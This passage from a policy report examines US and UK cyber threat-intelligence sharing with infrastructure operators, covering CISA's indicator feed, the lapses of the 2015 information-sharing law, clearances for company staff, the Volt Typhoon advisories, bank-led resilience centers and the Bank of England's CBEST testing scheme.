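| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The volume of indicators shared depended on one or two contributors at a time. It collapsed in 2022 after a federal partner that had been sharing about 9 million indicators stopped. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the feed's public collection and 83% of those in its federal collection. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

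The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value, since a million expired addresses would count the same as a million useful ones. DHS OIG (2020) had recommended getting participants to share more to improve quality, even when participation was near its peak. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* described further criticism in 2024 over falling participation and missing spending information.

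For its 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for feedback, but only ten replied, all of them private. They considered the feed useful, but organizations that value a service are probably more likely to answer questions about it.

Running the feed costs an average of $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The cost per user is lower, because the participants include ISACs, which can pass the indicators on. CISA plans to merge the feed into a newer platform that also carries other kinds of threat information, and to recruit participants more selectively. The Treasury has started its own feed for financial institutions, which may serve banks better than one designed for every industry.

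IC OIG's report was more favorable. The inspectors general concluded that sharing had improved in 2023 and 2024, and that agencies generally shared indicators in a timely and adequate way. But they counted sharing as timely if it happened in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible," a standard that a slow agency could meet. They checked whether agencies complied with the law and did not measure how many attacks the indicators stopped.

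### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The law in question is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015 but separate from the agency CISA. In *Implementation of CISA 2015*, GAO argued that companies and other non-federal bodies had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act. That seems too strong, since ISACs had already existed for 16 years, but the Act did lead to the automated tools and reduce the legal risk of using them.

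A utility that finds malicious software on its network may want to send the file's fingerprint to the government and to other utilities, but its lawyers might worry about the legal risks. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring their networks and sharing what they find, if they follow its rules. It also exempts sharing with competitors from antitrust law. When a company gives the government indicators such as the fingerprint, the Act keeps them out of public-records releases and limits regulators' use of them against lawful activities. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

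The Act's liability protection covers sharing information, but customers can still sue a utility for losing their data in a break-in. The Act also leaves sharing voluntary. It requires agencies to have procedures for sharing both classified and unclassified indicators, but an operator cannot use it to demand a capability assessment.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which expired on September 30, 2025. It has since renewed the Act through short extensions attached to spending bills, first until January 30, 2026, and later until the end of that September. Public Law 119-103, approved on September 2, 2026, moved the date to December 11, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2026). The protections have lapsed between extensions, but press reports differ on how many times. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's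 Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, refers to "a handful."

Both parties and the White House support a long renewal, but Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants the bill to include an amendment stopping the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act until 2035, one of which would also have protected companies retroactively for the lapse in fall 2025. DiMolfetta reported that banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November 2026 to put a renewal until 2035 in the annual defense bill.

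On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap spending bill that would extend the Act. Matishak expected Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who co-sponsored one of Peters's bills, to lead the committee in 2027, which should improve the chances of a long renewal.

So far there is little evidence that the uncertainty has done much damage. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change," but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from sharing. Ball testified that the law's expiry had not immediately harmed E-ISAC's operations, although he wanted Congress to renew it.

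Existing members can easily continue sharing because they have contracts, habits and contacts in place. A company considering sharing for the first time has to persuade its lawyers, who may reasonably ask what happens if the protections expire in a few weeks. The lapses are therefore likely to reduce the number of reports gradually, and the reduction would be hard to measure.

Daniel favored a medium-length renewal to give Congress time to update the Act for AI. He argued that the Act's definitions could already cover much of what companies need to share, but that it would help to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a copy. President Trump's AI task force met on November 12, 2026 to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes attributed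 this account to Reuters, which cited an administration spokesperson and reported only a discussion of possible approaches.

### Federal cuts and the companies' response

State and local governments lost legal certainty, and in 2025 CISA also ended its funding agreement with the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC. Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* that the agency offered grants, free tools and direct help instead. The nonprofit warned that the cuts would leave state and local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers, and MS-ISAC turned to membership fees.

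Fees are likely to exclude some of the places that most need the service. In a 2024 survey, 80% of the local governments that responded had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Many towns also run their own water or electricity systems. When a town leaves the center, it stops receiving warnings, and the other members no longer get its reports.

In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI to help state and local governments find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The pilot could save a small staff a lot of work, but fixing weaknesses does not reveal which foreign groups are interested in those governments.

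Daniel observed that CISA was also sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on smaller budgets and staff. In *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026), the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said he needed people who could "pivot from day to day." Hiring generalists may be sensible for an agency with limited resources, but it makes a utility with a question about substation equipment less likely to reach someone who understands it.

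Some of the largest operators have begun to organize without the government. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Geller (2026) reported in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that some operators of essential services were losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help. The alliance mainly aims to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

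The alliance brings together industries that depend on each other, which a center for one industry cannot easily do. A bank needs electricity and telephone lines, and a utility needs telephone lines and a way to pay its suppliers. The companies can plan together for failures in these services and share what they see on their networks.

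## Clearances for company staff and the public warnings about Volt Typhoon

An agency that wants operators to act on classified intelligence can give a few of their staff security clearances and share most of it with them, or it can publish a much-reduced version. The US government has cleared staff at infrastructure companies through a dedicated program since 2006. In 2023 and 2024, it issued public warnings about the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon.

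### The Private Sector Clearance Program

Security clearances normally go to people who work for the government or one of its contractors, and the security manager of a water company usually works for neither. DHS created the Private Sector Clearance Program for such people, and three of President Obama's executive orders now support it. The 2010 order put DHS in charge of a common set of rules for sharing classified information with companies and with state, local and tribal governments. The 2013 order required DHS to speed up clearances for operators' staff. The 2015 order covers cybersecurity in particular, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP* carries it out. Under those regulations, DHS does much of the work that a defense contractor's own security officer would do, which should help a company with no experience of handling classified information.

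The U.S. Code also requires DHS to make the clearance application process available to operators, industry councils and information-sharing groups, but this requirement does not entitle them to a clearance.

A federal official must nominate a company manager for a clearance. According to CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022), candidates must have a need to know, and must either sit on an industry council or association or have a job protecting infrastructure. The nominator fills in a form, which takes about ten minutes, and a senior official approves it. Once the form is approved, the manager supplies a Social Security number, completes the same long questionnaire as federal employees, and provides fingerprints and permission for a credit check. The DHS security office then makes the final decision, and it does not share the investigation file with the office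 running the program, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018).

The clearance for company staff is at the Secret level. Much of the most sensitive reporting on foreign intelligence services is Top Secret, so a cleared manager will often hear something closer to a tearline, a version of a report with the most sensitive details removed.

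In 2022, CISA expected 550 clearance forms a year, down from an earlier estimate of 660. That averages about 34 for each of the 16 critical industries. The number of newly cleared company staff must be lower still, because the form is also used for renewals and changes of employer, and CISA was extending it to state and local officials.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees security for railroads and pipelines as well as airports, sponsors its own candidates for clearances. GAO's *Surface Transportation Threats* reports that TSA started 124 applications for surface transportation in fiscal 2022 and between 34 and 50 in each other year from 2018 to 2023, for a total of 340. Over 3,000 private companies own and operate US pipelines alone, according to TSA's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021), so the great majority cannot have had anyone cleared this way. Some staff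 hold clearances through the FBI or the Defense or Energy Departments.

Public data on clearance waiting times is poor. ClearanceJobs (2017) found that Secret clearances at the Department of Energy were taking 182 days, against a goal of 74. More recent figures may be unreliable. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it sampled from agencies' reports to ODNI was inaccurate, mostly because agencies had not followed ODNI's guidance on how to calculate it.

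In August 2023 DHS discovered that TSA and CISA had been granting clearances to outsiders without the authority to do so, and told them to stop. The two agencies could still start applications and recommend a decision, but the department's central security office had to make the final one. Applicants would have noticed little difference, except perhaps a longer wait.

### Where a cleared manager can read anything

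GAO found that agencies typically share classified information with transportation companies in person. A Secret clearance doesn't come with an email account that can receive Secret material. TSA had 67 field intelligence officers at 64 airports, and DHS's intelligence office had placed at least one officer in each of 80 fusion centers, which are state and local offices for pooling information on crime and terrorism. These officers can brief a manager face to face or arrange a secure video call, and the fusion center officers can also provide access to a classified network.

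GAO counted 62 areas with a transportation asset at higher risk of attack. TSA had assigned officers to 30 of them, and DHS's intelligence office had assigned officers to 29. Pipeline companies were the worst served, because many have their headquarters in smaller towns. TSA had officers in only 29 of the 52 places where higher-risk pipeline companies were based. The TSA officer responsible for Albuquerque worked in El Paso, roughly 270 miles away, so a manager in Albuquerque might have to spend a day traveling to read a classified report without knowing beforehand whether it would be useful.

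To make these trips more worthwhile, TSA holds quarterly in-person sessions that include classified briefings. It also holds unclassified calls every two weeks. The group had 277 members by October 2023.

In practice, cleared managers receive little classified information. Nine of the 15 field officers GAO interviewed had rarely or never shared any with transportation companies between fiscal 2018 and 2023. Five others had done so between twice a year and once a month. Officers said that specific threats were uncommon and that they could usually share the important details in unclassified form. Even so, 14 of the 15 officers and 11 of 15 companies saw benefits in having cleared staff. Several valued the clearance mainly as a precaution, since an agency with urgent classified information would already have someone to call.

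Most of the companies were also satisfied with the information they got, but this is weak evidence that they were getting enough. The officers and companies were thinking largely of terrorism and ordinary crime, and a company that doesn't know about a spy in its network has no reason to complain that nobody warned it. GAO published these findings on February 7, 2024, the same day US agencies announced that Volt Typhoon had broken into transportation companies, among others, and had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years.

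GAO also found that officials and companies misunderstood the application process. Some TSA officers sent applicants to CISA, while CISA believed that TSA was primarily responsible. Some people wrongly thought that there was a limit on clearances per company, or that only top executives could apply. These mistakes probably kept some suitable people from applying, and they are easy to correct. By July 2025, TSA had written standard procedures and fact sheets, and GAO closed its two recommendations to the agency. CISA had emailed a fact sheet to its staff once, which GAO considered insufficient because new employees would not have it.

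### Clearances for a single briefing

The FBI showed in April 2013 that the government can skip most of this process. For most of a year, attackers had been flooding US banks' websites with traffic to knock them offline. The FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and security officers and brought them to more than 40 of its field offices for a single classified video conference, according to Carrier Management (2013). A senior FBI official said the participants learned "who was behind the keyboards." Schwartz (2013) reported in *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* that the clearances lasted one day.

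This meant that the banks didn't need to have cleared the right people months earlier, and a bank in Denver could use a room there. But the executives could not share the information with the engineers who were keeping the websites running. Knowing who the attackers were would not have helped the engineers much anyway. It was more useful for judging how long the attacks might last and whether paying off or prosecuting the attackers was realistic. In March 2016 the Justice Department made the attackers' identity public by charging seven Iranians who worked for companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

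One-day access works only if the government already knows whom to call and has something specific to tell them. It is far more useful during an attack than for deciding what to build. Similarly, if the Department of Energy orders emergency measures to protect the electric grid, it may give key staff at the affected companies temporary access to classified information about the emergency, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary access to classified and sensitive information*.

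### GAO's 2023 review of federal sharing

Companies have long complained about how the government shares threat information. In a 2010 GAO survey, only 27% of 56 industry representatives said the government was giving them timely and usable information on cyber threats to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data* (2010). They also complained that they lacked access to classified information.

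For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), GAO interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies: the sharing centers for electricity and for state and local governments, four industry councils, and a council of state and local officials. It asked open-ended questions about what helped and what hindered information sharing. Six obstacles each came up at least seven times in the answers.

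| Obstacle | Federal agencies (of 14) | Outside bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Limited funding and resources | 8 | 5 |
| Slow sharing | 7 | 3 |
| Too little voluntary sharing by companies | 9 | 0 |
| Information that operators cannot act on | 5 | 4 |
| Limited relationships | 6 | 2 |

Nine agencies named companies' reluctance to share as an obstacle, but none of the outside bodies did. Nine agencies also considered the government's own secrecy an obstacle. Many of them receive intelligence from other agencies and have to get permission before passing it on.

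Intelligence agencies hide the names of American companies in their reports to protect privacy. TSA said that if a classified report shows that a foreign hacker has targeted a US railroad, TSA may see only a generic label in place of the railroad's name. It then has to ask the originating agency to reveal the name, which it said was difficult. Until it gets the name, it cannot warn the railroad, even if the railroad's security chief has a clearance and works near a secure room.

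Other examples involved no classified information, so more clearances would not have helped. One industry council complained that the FBI did not tell election officials until March 2022 about attacks on them in October 2021. Companies with foreign operations could not always get documents marked "For Official Use Only," a restriction on unclassified material.

GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, measure whether its plans to improve sharing had any effect. It also recommended that CISA assess whether the existing mix of sharing methods made sense and whether the government should drop some of them. The agencies used 11 methods in total, and CISA used all of them. The White House office agreed with the finding but disagreed with the recommendation, while DHS accepted the recommendation to CISA.

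Both recommendations were still open when GAO last updated their status. In September 2025, CISA gave GAO agendas and notes from its monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies. GAO replied, in effect, that CISA had added a briefing without working out how it fitted with the other methods. That criticism seems fair. Agencies can easily count briefings and people with clearances, but they can't tell from those counts whether any operator changed its defenses after receiving classified information.

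### The pipeline briefings and the orders they supported

A secret briefing can be more useful when the government also orders companies to act. In May 2021 a criminal group's ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line to the East Coast. Until then, TSA had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines. Within weeks it ordered operators of critical pipelines to report cyberattacks and to each appoint at least two cybersecurity coordinators eligible for a clearance. Many of these coordinators then applied for clearances, which partly explains the jump in TSA's applications in 2022. The other reason was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made companies more curious about state hackers.

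TSA issued a second order in July 2021. A TSA official had told Congress that it would be "rather prescriptive" about the protections it required, according to FCW's *TSA preps second pipeline cyber directive* (2021). The order was Sensitive Security Information. Much like the protected documents at nuclear plants, such information is closed to the public, but uncleared employees may read it if their work requires it.

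The ransomware attack was a good reason to act, but criminals after money were only part of the threat. Foreign states were another part, and officials could discuss them in classified meetings. Transport Topics (2021) reported that a TSA official described "robust engagement, both at the classified and unclassified level" with pipeline and other transportation companies. In January 2022 the deputy energy secretary testified that his department also gave classified threat briefings to cleared people in industry. He was describing the whole energy sector, including oil and gas (Turk, 2022).

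The White House then took the same approach with railroads. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, said in July 2022 that it would invite every rail chief executive to a classified briefing while it pursued a similar order for the railroads, according to Nextgov's *Official* (2022). Executives from five of the seven largest US railroads attended the briefing on August 4, but those from Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern could not, according to CyberScoop's *White House to give aviation executives classified cyberthreat briefing*. TSA issued the railroad order that October.

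This division of labor makes sense because the order can direct thousands of employees without revealing any intelligence, while the briefing gives the few people who control the budget a reason to take the order seriously. An executive who has seen the evidence is less likely to comply only on paper or lobby against the order. But a briefing can convince executives that a threat is real without showing that a particular measure is the right response. Pipeline companies complained that the second order's detailed requirements did not suit their control equipment, and in July 2022 TSA replaced it with a version that set goals and let operators choose how to meet them.

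The government also began to make its case in public. On July 20, 2021, as TSA announced the second order, CISA and the FBI published an account of Chinese intrusions into gas pipeline companies between 2011 and 2013. The hackers had targeted 23 operators, with 13 confirmed break-ins. The agencies judged that China had wanted to be able to damage pipelines or disrupt their operation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive*, which formally confirmed the second order, cites this account.

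That was a genuine capability assessment that any pipeline engineer could read, but it came about eight years after the intrusions ended. An engineer choosing control equipment in 2015 would have had good reason to want it.

### What the Volt Typhoon advisories disclosed

The agencies moved faster with Volt Typhoon. On May 24, 2023, NSA, CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published a joint advisory on the group. Microsoft, which named the group, published its own report the same day. The US agencies and their partners issued a second, much more alarming advisory on February 7, 2024.

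| | Microsoft, May 2023 | Agencies, May 2023 | Agencies, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Nine kinds of organization, in Guam and elsewhere in the US | US critical infrastructure, with no industries named | Mainly communications, energy, transportation and water |
| Purpose | Probably to be able to cut communications between the US and Asia in a crisis (moderate confidence) | Not stated | To be able to disrupt physical equipment in a crisis or conflict (high confidence) |
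| Time active | Since mid-2021 | Not stated | At least five years in some networks |

Much of the first disclosure came from companies. The agencies credited private-sector partners with finding that the activity affected US infrastructure, and thanked 11 of them by name, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google's threat analysts and the network operator Lumen. These companies can see attacks across millions of customers' machines and publish what they see without asking an intelligence agency. Microsoft said more about the group's purpose than the governments did.

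The government contributed more to the second advisory, which drew on what government teams found while investigating and removing the intruders from victims' networks. At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months moving from machine to machine and reached a server that held saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. Elsewhere they stole diagrams of control equipment. The agencies argued that the choice of victims and the hackers' behavior did not fit ordinary spying, since a small water utility has little information that would interest an intelligence service.

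This was a clever way to publish a judgment about a foreign state's intentions. The agencies may well have had intercepted messages or human sources that supported it, but the advisory did not have to mention any, because readers could follow the argument from the victims' own records. The same approach would not work for an unused tool, which would have no victims to cite.

According to E-ISAC, utilities in CRISP had a seven-month head start on the first advisory. Other utilities then waited about eight more months for the official view of the group's aims.

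### What an operator could do with the text

Volt Typhoon is hard to describe with indicators because its traffic appears to come from ordinary American internet addresses and it uses victims' own software, a practice called living off the land. The first advisory therefore listed the commands the hackers typed. One copies the database where a Windows network stores its users' password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords). Another forwards traffic between machines.

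A utility with good records could search for these commands that afternoon. But administrators use many of the same commands for legitimate work, and the advisory warned readers not to assume that a match was malicious. Someone who knows what is normal on that network has to review any matches. Many organizations do not record typed commands, and a company that deletes its logs after 90 days cannot find out what happened four years ago.

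The second advisory put more weight on general measures, such as fixing internet-facing equipment promptly, replacing devices that manufacturers no longer support, using login methods that resist phishing, and storing logs centrally. None of this requires secret knowledge, and security agencies had recommended most of it for years. The advisory gave companies a new reason to act quickly, and a manager could now show the board an official statement that China was preparing to sabotage companies like theirs. A manager with a clearance could not have done that after a Secret briefing.

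The municipal electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, serves two small towns. Dragos, an industrial security company that later helped the utility, found that Volt Typhoon had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days, starting in February 2023. The May advisory came out about three months after the intrusion began, but the utility did not learn of the intruders until the FBI telephoned in November.

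So a public warning can reach a small utility without enabling it to find an intrusion. In this case the most valuable intelligence was that this particular utility was a victim, and the FBI could tell it so without giving anyone a clearance. One case does not show how many other small operators found intruders after reading the advisory. But it suggests that when the government knows who a victim is, a direct call is more useful than a clearance or an advisory.

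### What the attackers learned

Public warnings also show the hackers what defenders can see. Volt Typhoon knew after the May 2023 warning which of its commands defenders were looking for, and after the one in February 2024 that investigators had examined several victims' networks and traced its presence back five years.

There is surprisingly little evidence that the public warnings changed Volt Typhoon's behavior. The intruders stayed in Littleton's network for about six months after the first advisory, and the second advisory described broadly the same methods as the first. This fits the idea that attackers find it harder to change their methods than their network addresses. The group may also have had little reason to change if it expected most utilities not to act on the advice.

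The group responded more visibly when the government attacked its infrastructure. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, deleted the group's malware from hundreds of US routers, most of them old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Within days, Lumen saw the group trying to recapture routers. In November 2024 SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organizations' security, reported that the group had rebuilt its network of routers, again largely from outdated models.

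Lumen reported in August 2024 that, since at least June, hackers had been exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Versa Director, software that internet providers use to manage customers' networks. It attributed the attacks to Volt Typhoon with moderate confidence and identified four US victims. Breaking into a provider offers a route to many of its customers. The attacks are only weak evidence that the advisories prompted the group to look for new flaws, because a capable group would probably do so whether or not anyone had published its old methods.

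On balance, publishing the Volt Typhoon warnings looks like the right choice. The earlier calculation about leaks suggested that telling everyone can be better than telling a hundred operators when many stand to benefit. Thousands of utilities were potential targets, the companies had already found much of the evidence themselves, and the agencies did not reveal whatever sources they had. The case for publishing would be weaker if the information had come from one informant or if only three companies were at risk. US agencies published another advisory in 2026, on the copying of AI models.

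It is less clear whether the campaign has failed. In July 2025 Kristina Walter, a senior NSA official, told a conference that the hackers had "really failed" to stay hidden in American networks for the long term, and credited joint work by government and industry. This may be true of the networks that investigators have examined, but the claim cannot cover intruders whom nobody has found.

The agencies' assessment of Volt Typhoon's purpose has held up better. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but the American officials present took them as an admission and a warning. China publicly denies responsibility.

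Dragos disputes that the danger has passed. Its annual review, published in February 2026, reported that Voltzite, a group it tracks that overlaps with Volt Typhoon, remained active throughout 2025. According to the review, the hackers used cellular modems to get into US pipeline operations, reached the workstations that engineers use to program control equipment, and copied configuration files and alarm data that could help them work out how to stop a pipeline. Dragos has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells protection against such attacks, but it also works inside the control networks that the CRISP sensors and most government monitoring do not cover.

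## Banks that test themselves against intelligence-led attack scenarios

Large banks help shape the threat intelligence they receive. In the US, they founded a center that works out which financial systems matter most and tells government agencies, so the agencies know what to look for. In Britain, banks hire private firms to describe their likely attackers, and separate testers then imitate those attackers on the banks' live systems.

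### The center founded by the largest US banks

In October 2016 the banks' information sharing and analysis center (FS-ISAC) announced an offshoot, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center. It grew out of a meeting that year of the six biggest US banks and the custody banks, which hold securities for investors, according to Fortune's *U.S. Banking Group Forms Unit Aimed at Reducing Cyber Risk* (2016). FS-ISAC (2016) gave the new center the job of working with the government to find and reduce cyber risks to the financial system as a whole. The center would do more strategic analysis than FS-ISAC, according to SecurityWeek's *FS-ISAC Launches Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center*.

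The new center starts with the damage an attack could do rather than with traces of past attacks. Its members choose a service that many institutions depend on, such as large payments between banks, and identify the software, data and suppliers it needs. They then consider how far and how fast a failure would spread. Corrupted payment records, for example, could leave hundreds of banks unsure what they owe each other, while a broken website would hurt only one bank.

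The members' list is meant to help agencies know what to watch for. Suppose most of the big banks check their payments overnight with a program from one small software company. An intelligence analyst who had never heard of the company would probably ignore a report that a foreign service had bought a copy of the program, but one who had seen the banks' list would recognize a possible plan to disrupt payments. The list gives the agency knowledge about banking that it could not easily get from its own sources. The list would also be very useful to an attacker, so the banks need to protect it nearly as carefully as an agency protects its reports.

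In 2020, large energy companies joined, and the organization became the Analysis and Resilience Center. Citi's *2025 Public Sector Perspectives* (2025) presents it as an example of industry cooperation. The center can't do much directly for small banks, which are not members, but they benefit if the payment system keeps running.

### Project Indigo

The center also took part in Project Indigo, a pilot exchange with US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. CyberScoop's *Inside 'Project Indigo,' the quiet info-sharing program* revealed the project in 2018, when the center had eight members, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs.

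A Cyber Command spokesman confirmed that the pilot started in 2017. Military staff learned about the risks to payment systems and watched exercises in which participants practiced recovering from an attack. Later, they received two samples of anonymized threat information. In one case, the center sent public indicators of North Korean hacking along with indicators the banks had seen themselves.

Two samples is very little from eight banks of that size. A person familiar with the project told CyberScoop that the banks were not yet willing to share at a level that would be "truly useful" to Cyber Command. They shared only information that was not exclusive to one institution. Their caution is understandable, because exclusive information could identify the victim, but Cyber Command probably missed the most revealing evidence as a result.

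Most of the information went from the banks to the military. In return, the banks could hope for insight into the attackers, or for Cyber Command to disrupt the attackers' operations if the Pentagon approved. CyberScoop reported no case of either. Disruption would protect a bank without anyone sharing classified intelligence with it, though the protection might be brief, as it was after the FBI's operation against Volt Typhoon.

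A US official called the project "classic mission creep," because DHS was supposed to lead the government's work with companies. Jason Healey of Columbia University, a former intelligence officer, considered it a pragmatic step forward. At a conference in 2018, a senior Cyber Command official suggested that if JPMorgan wanted to meet the military halfway, it would have to let Cyber Command monitor its networks. The remark stunned some of the audience, but electric utilities in CRISP let a government laboratory do something similar.

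Cyber Command has since offered companies in every industry a more open exchange called UNDERADVISEMENT, which began around the 2020 election. The U.S. Treasury's *Project Fortress Brochure*, which advertises the exchange to financial firms, describes it as voluntary, unclassified and reciprocal, with each side knowing who the other is. The Record's *U.S. Cyber Command, Under Advisement team* quoted an official who wanted more resources because the work fell on a "small handful" of people.

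### The Solarium Commission's proposal

The largest banks had the money and influence to arrange this for themselves. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to propose a national cyber strategy, proposed government support for the most important companies in every industry. Companies designated as "systemically important critical infrastructure" would get dedicated intelligence support and some protection from lawsuits in return for meeting security standards. The commission also wanted the intelligence agencies to have a regular way of finding out what companies needed to know.

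NIAC, a council of executives and officials, advises the president on infrastructure. Its *Actionable Cyber Intelligence* built on the commission's work and proposed a Critical Infrastructure Command Center, a classified space for senior executives and cyber experts from energy, finance and communications.

Congress adopted many of the commission's ideas but not the designation. In July 2022 the House passed a version sponsored by Representative Langevin, a member of the commission, as part of the annual defense bill. Industry groups, including banking groups, objected that it would add to the rules companies already faced, and the final bill in December left it out. The big banks had little to gain from the designation because they already had their own center and several regulators, though a water company might have gained more.

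In April 2024 President Biden told CISA to keep a confidential list of "systemically important entities" and use it to decide whom to help first. That was the easiest part of the proposal to carry out. A company on the list still had no right to a capability assessment.

### How a CBEST test works

British banks get a description of their likely attackers as part of a test. In June 2013 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for dangers to the whole financial system, recommended testing how well the most important firms could resist cyberattacks. The Bank launched the CBEST scheme a year later with 36 firms, including large banks, exchanges and payment systems. *Cyber resilience* (Gracie 2015), a speech by one of the Bank's executive directors, described the scheme as voluntary. According to the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators now request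 tests as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one.

The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides a test into four stages.

| Stage | Usual length | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | The bank and regulator agree which services to test, and the bank hires licensed firms |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | An intelligence firm profiles likely attackers and writes attack scenarios |
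| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | Testers carry out the scenarios on live systems |
| Closure | 4 weeks | The bank and regulator agree on a repair plan |

A test takes 9 to 12 months on average, and the regulator then follows the repairs for another 6 to 12 months or more.

Only a small group of senior staff at the bank know about the test. The people who watch the network for intruders are not among them, so their response should be more realistic than that of guards at a US nuclear plant, who know weeks ahead that mock attackers are coming.

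The intelligence firm writes two reports. For the first, it studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for exposed servers, leaked documents and useful details about employees. The second describes the aims, resources and methods of the groups most likely to attack the bank, and sets out fictional scenarios based on real attacks. The bank contributes its own threat assessment, an overview of the systems to test and details of recent incidents, because the firm has about ten weeks and must obey the law, while a real attacker might spend months discovering some of this information.

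The regulator gets at least a week to read the drafts, then discusses them with the bank and both sets of contractors in a three-hour workshop. The reports become final only after the intelligence firm has dealt with the regulator's comments.

Suppose the second report describes a criminal group that breaks in through suppliers and sends fraudulent payments. The testers might email a payments clerk from what looks like a supplier's account, steal the clerk's password and work their way toward the payment system. They would stop once they had shown they could send a payment. If they got stuck, the bank could give them a "leg up," such as a working staff account, so they had time to test the defenses further in. The regulator has to agree to this, and the testers record it in their report.

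The scheme leaves out some attacks. Testers do not flood a bank's website with traffic, break into its buildings or actually destroy anything. The guide suggests that banks explore such scenarios separately.

### The shrinking role of GCHQ

In the early years, Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, checked the profiles. Gracie said the tests drew on both government and commercial intelligence. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016), GCHQ typically spent three weeks reviewing both draft reports, then attended the workshop and presented its own findings about threats. Not every test required this review, but when one did, the intelligence firm had to incorporate GCHQ's comments before the reports became final.

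The 2024 guide lists only the regulator, the bank's small group and the two kinds of hired firm as participants. The published procedure no longer includes a review by GCHQ, though the regulator may still consult the agency informally. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comments on each year's findings and runs a free warning service that the regulator expects banks to have joined.

Government experts have also helped design common tests. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the Bank planned to test critical firms against a single "threat" set by the regulators and the NCSC. Finadium later reported that the Financial Policy Committee would rely on experts such as the NCSC for its cyber stress tests, which measure how quickly firms can restore vital services. The committee can base an economic stress test on past recessions, but it has no comparable history of cyberattacks. Preparing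 one scenario for the whole industry also takes an agency much less time than reviewing every bank's profile.

### What the tests have found

By June 2017, 31 of the 34 firms then at the core of the financial system had finished a test and two more were close to finishing, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2017). The first round had so far taken about three years.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 tests on banks, insurers, asset managers and other financial firms. The testers imitated capable state hackers, organized criminals and malicious insiders, and used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per test. The regulators did not publish the number of failed attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

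Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Some firms had not installed software fixes. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets or shared folders, and help desks did little to check who was calling. Too many accounts had broad powers, networks lacked internal barriers, and poorly adjusted monitoring tools missed the early stages of attacks.

The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* listed many of the same problems, including administrator accounts that needed only a password. The Bank's *2023 CBEST Thematic* came from an earlier round of tests. The FCA's *Cyber resilience good practice for firms*, which announced the first annual findings to appear in full, also stressed basic precautions. The repeated findings suggest that many firms read about other firms' mistakes without correcting their own, though they do not prove that the same banks keep failing, because different firms take part each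 year.

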